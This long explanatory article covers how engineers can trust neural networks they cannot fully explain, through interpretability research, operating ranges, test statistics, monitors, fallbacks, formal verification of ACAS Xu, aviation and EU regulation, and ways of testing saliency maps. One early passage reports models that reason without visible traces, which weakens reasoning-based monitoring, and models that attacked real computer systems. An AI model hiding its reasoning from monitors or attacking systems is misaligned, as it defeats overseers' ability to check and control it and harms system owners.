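Any engineer who reads this formula will notice that the length is missing, which is much harder to see in a list of weights.

### Giving up on a full explanation

Two leading interpretability teams have recently stopped trying to explain entire networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Its team had aimed to understand networks completely but found this difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within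 about 18 months.

Lindsey's other reasons are about urgency. People often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes down, but Anthropic's recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also need to know why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

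Some newer tools still depend on gradients. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* averages gradients over many positions in many texts to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into groups, averages each group separately, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

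Others think a full explanation is more achievable than it seemed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception-V1. After changes to the architecture, but not to the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. If this is right, the poor result that Geirhos and colleagues got from Inception-V1 may partly reflect an unusually messy network, though their mathematical argument would still apply.

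Cammarata also examined a language model with 32 billion weights, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers. If they are correct, researchers could study neurons directly and rely less on autoencoders, which introduce reconstruction errors.

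A forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), summarises further evidence from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions of neurons helped predict when they would be active. The reply praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether its findings apply to models with secret architectures.

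Knowing what each neuron does would make it much easier to look for faults, but an engineer would still have to work out what thousands of them do together. A crack detector might have one neuron that detects dark lines and another that detects wet concrete, and still miss every crack in a wet wall because of how a later layer combines their outputs.

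## What do engineers rely on when they cannot explain a model?

An engineer can find out that a crack detector fails on wet walls by testing it on photographs of cracked wet walls, without knowing what any of its neurons do. If reliability can justify trust without an explanation, as Durán and Formanek argue, engineers need to show that the model is reliable. They can define the conditions in which it is supposed to work, test it in those conditions, monitor it in use and keep a fallback ready. For some networks, they can also prove that a particular failure never happens. Each of these measures misses some failures.

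### Operating ranges

An *operating range* is a written description of the conditions in which a model is meant to work. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for two in its concept paper on machine learning (2024). One covers the whole system, and a more detailed one covers the part that contains the network. Developers use the detailed description to choose training data and to monitor inputs in service. For a crack detector, it might specify the camera's distance from the wall, the lighting, the type of concrete and whether the wall can be wet.

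A minimum and maximum for each input may not be enough to define the operating range. Suppose the beam catalogue described earlier contains lengths from 1 to 3 m and depths from 50 to 150 mm. The lengthened beam, 2.2 m long and 100 mm deep, is within both limits, but the network's prediction for it was too low. The operating range also has to restrict the ratio of depth to length, which was the same for every beam in the catalogue.

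An engineer who knows beam theory would probably think of the ratio. Listing everything that matters in a photograph is harder. For example, a new camera might sharpen its images automatically, and nobody would have thought to record how sharp the old ones were.

The operating range can also change while the network stays the same. EASA gives the example of a company that wants to use a function approved for one airport at another. The company would have to reassess the range's limits and collect data to cover the differences.

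### How much a perfect test score shows

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

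p ≈ 3/n

If a crack detector finds the crack in all of 300 photographs, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of cracks. This upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for n photographs with no misses. With one miss, it rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 photographs.

The calculation works only if the test photographs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the ones in use. Three hundred frames from a video of one wall are closer to one trial than to 300. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over the whole mix. If a detector passes 3,000 tests, of which only 30 involve wet walls, the bound is 0.1% overall but about 10% for wet walls. An engineer who suspects a problem with wet walls should therefore photograph more of them, even if the test then matches the conditions in use less closely.

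Testing a system for long enough to show that disasters are very rare is impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or around 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system, such as aircraft controls, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once every ten billion hours, so the average wait for a single failure would be about 1.1 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They were writing about conventional software, but the calculation depends only on how often the system fails, so it applies equally to a neural network.

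Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and the last bug to be fixed would take about 340,000 years to appear. A neural network may not even follow such a trend, because retraining it to fix one failure can cause others.

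Testing is more practical for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a system that receives one input a day, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. A surrogate that an engineer consults once a day is used just as rarely, but someone also has to find the right answer for each test. If that takes an hour of simulation, the same number of tests would take about 48,000 years.

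Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a lower reliability target or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

Modest reliability is often enough in engineering. If a team checks every final design with a conventional solver, a surrogate that is badly wrong on one design in a thousand mostly wastes some time. The team can show that the error rate is no higher than that with 3,000 successful tests.

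### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor checks whether each input is within the operating range. For a beam, it can compare a few dimensions with their limits. For a photograph, it might measure how far the network's activations are from those for the training images. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aviation, includes this kind of monitoring in its analysis of a system that visually detects other aircraft.

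Monitors can raise many false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 photographs are outside the range, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the others. It will flag 90 unusual photographs and 999 ordinary ones, so about 92% of its alarms will be false. Inspectors may start to ignore them. The engineer can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more unusual photographs.

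A monitor of this kind also can't catch a failure on an input that looks normal. It is especially likely to miss failures caused by shortcuts. If a network has learned to diagnose a disease from a hospital tag, an X-ray with that tag will look normal to the monitor, because many of the training images had the tag too.

Engineers can also check the output. For example, they could compare a surrogate's prediction for a complicated bracket with a rough hand calculation, and reject the prediction if the two differ by more than a factor of two. This would catch absurd answers but would miss smaller errors, such as the beam network's prediction of 4 mm instead of 5.3 mm.

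Finally, engineers can keep measuring the model's accuracy after it goes into use. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking developers how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. For a crack detector, an inspector would recheck some of the walls it passed. If the detector reports no crack in 10,000 photographs, and the inspector rechecks a random 300 of them and finds none, the 3/n rule still allows for up to about 100 missed cracks in the whole set.

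### Fallbacks

When a monitor raises an alarm, a fallback has to take over. This might be a conventional calculation, a person, a second network or a safe stop. The fallback is most useful if it rarely fails at the same time as the model.

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on this. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about

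3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run a second, the system then has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failing in an hour. But if the three versions always failed on the same inputs, voting wouldn't help, and the chance would be about 1 in 280, over 300,000 times higher.

Real programs are somewhere in between. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

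Testing can easily miss joint failures in more reliable systems. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a team could test them for 100 years and probably not see it happen.

Neural networks trained on the same photographs may be even more likely to share faults than programs written by separate teams. A fallback that works differently is safer. For instance, a hand calculation based on beam theory includes the beam's length, which the network did not use.

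People also work differently from networks, but the lung-lesion experiment suggested that they are not automatically a good fallback. EASA warns in its 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks for training, alerts, clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system and recover. It adds in its 2024 paper that, as a system becomes more reliable, people may come to depend on it without understanding its limits, which makes mistakes more likely when it fails.

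The fallback must also have time to act. An engineer can wait overnight for a solver to replace a surrogate's answer, but a pilot can't wait that long for advice on avoiding another aircraft.

### Proving what a network will do

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to check every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time. The engineer states a property that the network should have, and a program looks for an input in the region that violates it. If the program proves that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

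The spring network from the start provides a small example. After training, its prediction for a load of x is 1.5 × max(0, x). Suppose the engineer wants every prediction for loads between −2 and 2 kN to be within 0.1 mm of the true value, 1.5x. There are two cases:

- If x is zero or more, the prediction is 1.5x and the error is zero.
- If x is negative, the prediction is 0 and the error is −1.5x, which exceeds 0.1 mm whenever x is below about −0.067.

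The property is therefore false, and a load of −1 kN is a *counterexample*. But if the engineer had asked only about loads between 0 and 2 kN, the program would have proved the property and the fault would have remained.

Each ReLU, or max(0, z), doubles the number of cases to check. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), far too many to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to avoid checking most of them.

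Their program extends the *simplex method*, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate quantities, which need not match at first. It then corrects the mismatches one by one as it searches for a counterexample. It considers a ReLU's two cases separately only after correcting that ReLU five times.

Simple bounds remove many other cases. If the value going into a ReLU is 2x − 1 and x is between 1 and 3, that value is between 1 and 5, so the ReLU never outputs zero and the program can ignore that case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs into cases was enough to settle the rest.

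The search can still take a very long time. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-complete*, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, a size that was a concern for aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It uses the distance between the drone and another aircraft, and their directions and speeds, to score five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

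Earlier work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of these had gone wrong, the 3/n rule would only have shown a failure rate below about two in a million encounters. Reluplex could instead examine all the inputs in a region. The table shows six of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
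| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
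| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

For the last property in the table, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. This confirmed a problem that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it.

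The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable because the engineers had written down a property they did not need. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away.

A proof covers exactly what the property states. The proof for an approaching intruder applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying faster than certain speeds. It shows that the network will recommend some turn, but not that the turn will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues leave that question to future work. A proof about the network also can't rule out a faulty sensor that reports the wrong distance.

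The Reluplex method is sound in exact arithmetic, but the program uses rounded numbers for speed. It regularly measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it if it gets too large, though Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

### Verifying other kinds of network

For many networks, the hardest part of verification is writing down the right property. Suppose an engineer checks the beam surrogate against the property "making a beam longer never makes it bend less". The faulty network ignores length, so its prediction never changes and it passes. A better property is "making a beam 10% longer, with the same load, material and cross-section, makes it bend at least 25% more". The true increase for a slender beam is about 33%, so a good surrogate should pass and the faulty one fails.

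Nobody can write a similar inequality to define whether a photograph contains a crack. Engineers can instead check for *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a photograph don't alter the network's answer. Katz and colleagues checked it for five arbitrary inputs to one of the collision-avoidance networks. For one input, they proved in about four hours that changing the input numbers by up to 0.1, on the network's own scale, could not alter the advice. For another, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it.

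A robust network can still give wrong answers. A detector that reports "no crack" for every photograph is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. The proof also covers only inputs close to one particular input, and Katz and colleagues could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

Reluplex's run times are from 2017, so they are a poor guide to what the best tools can do now. Researchers have also extended the approach to other types of network, such as convolutional networks (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). Even with faster software, engineers still have to say precisely what a network should do.

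### What regulators ask for

Conventional aviation standards require developers to write down what software should do and then show that the code does it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that these standards are insufficient for AI, because a network's behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements.

EASA's 2024 concept paper proposes *learning assurance*. Developers would have to take planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, and show that the network performs well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. EASA would not initially accept machine learning in components at aviation's two most critical development levels, because it does not yet have ways to meet some of the objectives that apply there.

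The paper also calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, and defines it as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in enough detail and at the right time, about how the system produces its results. A pilot needs a quick, simple explanation, while an accident investigator may need to know much more about the network.

Developers would have to identify who needs explanations and why. At a minimum, explanations used in development should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. They do not replace testing. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical without confidence in the system's performance.

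Surrogates have to meet the same objectives, plus two more. Developers must record how accurate the original simulation is and deal with any extra uncertainty from replacing it. If the surrogate replaces the simulation completely, it should be as credible as the simulation, or the developers should compensate for the difference. According to EASA's 2026 paper, a tool may not need formal qualification if engineers fully and independently check its outputs.

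None of these EASA texts is binding yet. EASA describes the 2024 paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new version that covers more kinds of AI and more autonomous systems, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA had separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal was due to follow in 2026.

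ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI safety in road vehicles. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires a manufacturer to follow it.

Three articles of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, are especially relevant to what engineers must show about a *high-risk* system. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. None of these articles specifically requires a gradient picture or a complete account of how a network works.

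Although the Act entered into force in August 2024, these requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to make sure companies have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before they must comply.

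Aviation follows a partly separate route. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety law, and EASA's proposed specifications are meant to adapt the high-risk requirements to aircraft and air traffic control.

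## What evidence should a visualisation pass before an engineer relies on it?

A gradient picture can help an engineer find faults, or form part of the case for using a model. How much testing the picture needs depends on what the engineer claims it shows. The claims in this table run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Test | What passing leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The picture depends on what the network learned | Randomise the weights and redraw it | Whether the picture is right |
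| The method can find what a network uses | Try it on a network for which the answer is known | Whether it works on the engineer's own network |
| This network uses the highlighted feature | Change the feature and see whether the output changes as predicted | Whether the same is true of other inputs |
| The network uses the feature in general | Repeat the test on new machines or sites | Whether the picture helps anyone |
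| The picture improves decisions | Compare people's decisions with and without it | Whether the model is safe to use |

The randomisation test, described earlier, is only a minimum, because pure noise would pass it.

### Claims that could be wrong

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition and too little on claims that an experiment could refute. They advise being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

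They show how to strengthen a vague claim, using neurons that respond to particular features:

- **Very weak:** these neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
- **Weak:** if such neurons matter, we should find some. This is testable, but they could exist without mattering.
- **Average:** disabling them will lower the network's accuracy.
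- **Strong:** disabling a neuron that responds to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, by an amount that depends on how selective the neuron is. The claim also states what should happen instead if the network spreads the feature over many neurons.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for a stable part of the model that can be changed, a predictable effect from changing it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The claim that "the network looks at the crack" provides none of these. A better claim is that replacing the crack with plain concrete will at least halve the crack score, while replacing an equal area elsewhere will change it by less than a tenth.

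### Planted answers

A real network may have learned a shortcut, so nobody knows in advance which pixels it depends on. Researchers therefore build test cases where those pixels are known.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on small networks whose weights were set by hand, so that the features each network uses are known. A network trained on artificial data might not use the feature planted in the data, so a map that missed the feature could still be correct. One of the hand-built networks depends on an input whose value is zero, like a patient's heart rate after the heart has stopped. Gradient times input always gives such an input a score of zero. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in a popular software library, so they can be used to check code as well as methods.

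Hand-built networks are much simpler than trained ones. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine explanation methods on trained models instead. They started from FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of computer-drawn birds with separate parts, such as a beak and wings. They measured how much a model depends on the wings by removing them and recording how far the model's score fell. The FunnyBirds training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not unlike the images used in training.

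The tests used silhouettes of the birds, time series tracing each silhouette's outline, and tables with three numerical inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, and RISE hides random parts of the input. The results below give the similarity to the known answer, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
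| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |

No method did well on everything. The gradient's score on tables is also less impressive than it looks, because the known answer was the change in output when one input fell by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients compared each input with zero instead, so their lower score doesn't mean they were wrong.

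Engineers can test a visualisation on data that resembles their own but has a known answer built in. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that adds a distinguishing feature to artificial signals at a known time and checks whether maps find it. *CS-SHAP* (2025) uses simulated vibration signals with one component shared by all classes and another unique to each fault. A good attribution should assign no importance to the shared component. For a detector of hairline cracks, the planted objects should be tiny, like some of the shapes that *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places on busy backgrounds to challenge coarse maps.

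### Deletion tests

A method that finds planted answers may still fail on the engineer's own network. To check a particular visualisation, an engineer can delete the parts of the input it highlights and see whether the output changes.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes the usual procedure. A program deletes pixels from most to least highlighted and plots the network's probability for a class against the share of pixels deleted. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The area is 0.1 if the probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of pixels, and 0.5 if it falls steadily over the whole image.

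The test needs a control, because deleting almost anything might lower the probability. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) reports that deleting the highest-ranked parts of vibration data had more effect than deleting random parts. This is some evidence for the maps, but a few frequency bands can hold most of a signal's energy, so random deletions may remove very little of it. A harder test would be to delete low-ranked parts that have as much energy as the highest-ranked ones.

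An average score can also hide a failure on one class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), deleting parts of signals in the FordB dataset hardly affected predictions for one class but had widely varying effects on the other. This could happen with a fault detector that outputs "healthy" by default, because deleting parts of a healthy signal would not change its output.

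A more basic problem is that an image with missing pixels is unlike the training data. The output might change because the image is strange, even if the deleted pixels did not matter. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they deleted a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with 90% of their pixels missing reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, but the original network could not use it.

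### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed *remove and retrain*, or ROAR:

1. Use the method under test to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, such as 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the method found the important pixels, a network retrained without them should do badly. The first check of this test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. It deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

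They then tested 18 variants of the methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks on each altered dataset. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, so a lower number is better for the method:

| Ranking of pixels | Food | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
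| Integrated gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3% | 12.4% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, partly because the rankings kept the signs, so a pixel with a large negative derivative counted as unimportant. Ignoring the signs made these methods slightly better than random. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did far better than any of them.

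The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one the engineer wants to understand. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from a hospital tag, and a map correctly highlights the tag. When ROAR removes the tag and trains a new network, that network can learn to use the lesion instead, and its accuracy stays high. ROAR would then give the correct map a bad score.

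*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that if replacing part of the input changes a trained model's output, the replacement is clearly the cause. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to an input unlike that data may not. Deletion without retraining therefore tests the network being explained, but on inputs unlike its training data. ROAR avoids this mismatch by retraining on the altered inputs, but this means it tests a different network.

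The shape of the deleted area also affects the ROAR result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from bird photographs without using any map. After retraining, accuracy was 62.0% if the missing pixels were scattered and 5.3% if they formed a single rectangle. Blurring a map makes the deleted patches larger. It improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it cannot add information about the network. This effect may explain some of Squared SmoothGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the method tended to remove whole objects.

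*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that the outline of the removed area can also contain a lot of information about the class. For example, a new network might recognise a bird from a bird-shaped grey hole.

ROAR is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for checking a single visualisation. To check one visualisation, an engineer can make realistic changes to the input, such as covering a crack with concrete from elsewhere in the same photograph. The engineer can also include inputs with missing parts in the training data, as FunnyBirds does.

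### An invented example: a vibration classifier

Suppose a motor turns 25 times a second and one of its bearings has a damaged outer ring. The balls strike the damaged spot 3.2 times per turn, so the vibration pulses at 3.2 × 25 = 80 Hz. A neural network receives a spectrum, which shows how strongly the vibration pulses at each frequency, and gives a fault score from 0 to 1. It gives this bearing a score of 0.95, and a saliency map highlights the band from 72 to 84 Hz.

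The highlighted band doesn't prove that the network has learned to detect the damage, because it also contains 75 Hz, which is three times the motor's speed. If all the faulty bearings in the training data ran at 25 turns a second and all the healthy ones at 30, the network could get every answer right from the motor speed alone, and its map might look the same. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) confirms that highlighted bands sometimes match known fault frequencies, but reports that experts usually have to judge by eye whether a map is plausible.

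A third possibility is that the network learned to treat a peak at exactly 80 Hz as a sign of a fault, regardless of the speed.

Before running any tests, the engineer writes down a hypothesis: *the score depends on peaks at 3.2 times the motor speed and its multiples, whatever that speed is*. The multiples matter because the damage also produces peaks at 160 and 240 Hz, which the network could use if only the 80 Hz peak were missing. The three explanations predict different scores:

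| Test | Fault frequency at any speed | Peaks at fixed frequencies | Motor speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty bearing at 25 turns a second | High | High | High |
| Same recording without the fault peaks | Low | Low | High |
| Same recording without the motor-speed peaks | High | High | Low |
| Healthy bearing at 25 turns a second | Low | Low | High |
| Faulty bearing at 30 turns a second | High | Low | Low |

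The engineer removes a peak by lowering it to the level of the neighbouring frequencies, which keeps the spectrum fairly realistic. As a control, they also remove equally large peaks at unrelated frequencies, which should make little difference. The last two tests use unedited real recordings, so unrealistic inputs cannot explain their results.

The engineer also decides in advance that "high" means above 0.8 and "low" means below 0.2. The explanation fails if the typical score in any row is outside the predicted range, or if removing the control peaks lowers the score to 0.8 or less.

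Suppose the five scores are 0.95, 0.10, 0.93, 0.08 and 0.15. The first four match the hypothesis, and the last refutes it. The network detects a real sign of damage, but only at one motor speed. The map of the original recording was correct, yet an engineer who relied on it would miss faults at 30 turns a second. Adding recordings at several speeds to the training data might fix the problem, and the engineer could then repeat the tests.

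### New bearings

A network can also learn to recognise individual bearings. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing-fault classifiers, most of which reported accuracies above 98%. Eight split their recordings into training and test sets at random, nine split them by operating conditions such as load, and one did not describe its split. Either kind of split can put recordings of the same bearing in both sets.

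In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers tested networks on new bearings. But those networks had also trained on fewer bearings, which could explain part of the fall. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. In one simulation, a model using only the genuine signs of a fault could reach at most 90.3% accuracy. The models exceeded this limit on bearings they had trained on, which they could do only by using features that identified those bearings.

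The engineer should therefore repeat the vibration tests on bearings that are new to the network, and count each bearing once, however many recordings it has. If the explanation holds for all 20 new faulty bearings, by the 3/n rule from the previous section it could still fail for up to about 15% of similar ones.

### Testing pictures with the people who use them

A correct explanation may still not help a mechanic decide whether to stop the motor. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of evaluation:

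| Level | People | Task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task, or part of it | Factory workers inspect circuit boards |
| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified task | Volunteers predict whether a network will answer "wolf" or "husky" |
| Functionally grounded | None | An automatic measure | A deletion test |

They consider automatic measures most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation. The wolf and husky study supports this, because a common deletion measure did not predict which maps helped people.

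Simplified experiments can be a good guide if they keep the essential parts of the task. Senoner and colleagues repeated their circuit-board experiment with non-experts recruited online. Heatmaps raised the non-experts' balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers.

For the vibration classifier, an engineer could give a group of mechanics the fault scores for 100 motors and show the maps to a randomly chosen half of the mechanics. The engineer could then open the bearings to see who was right. The motors should include some that the network gets wrong, since the radiologists described earlier overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the maps with explanations written by people. A short note from an expert, such as "strong pulses at 80 Hz, which suggests outer-ring damage", might help a mechanic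 more than a map.

### Matching the evidence to the use

An engineer debugging a prototype can reasonably use a map that has passed only the randomisation test. Leavitt and Morcos point out that an interpretability method can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. If the suggestion is wrong, the engineer has wasted an afternoon. Other uses need more evidence:

| Use | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
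| Looking for faults in a prototype | The map changes when the weights are random, and the engineer tests each suspicion directly |
| Reporting what a model relies on | The method finds planted answers, and interventions with controls give the predicted results on new cases |
| Helping an inspector | Inspectors make better decisions with the map, including when the model is wrong |
| Supporting a safety claim | The explanation passes every test that the argument depends on, across the whole operating range, and separate tests measure how often the model fails |

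A safety claim needs the separate tests because a correct explanation doesn't give a failure rate. A network can use the right fault frequency and still miss damage too faint to produce a clear peak. A verified explanation can strengthen the claim, though. If the vibration classifier had passed at 25 and 30 turns a second, the engineer would have some reason to expect it to work at 27. A direct test at 27 would be stronger evidence, and it would be easy to do here.

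Some systems may not need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim say this is true when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied a problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it. Their examples include aircraft collision avoidance. They think explanations are more useful when nobody can list everything that might go wrong, as with a crack detector that has to work on any wall. A map might then reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of, like the source tag on the horse photographs, and engineers could test for that shortcut directly.
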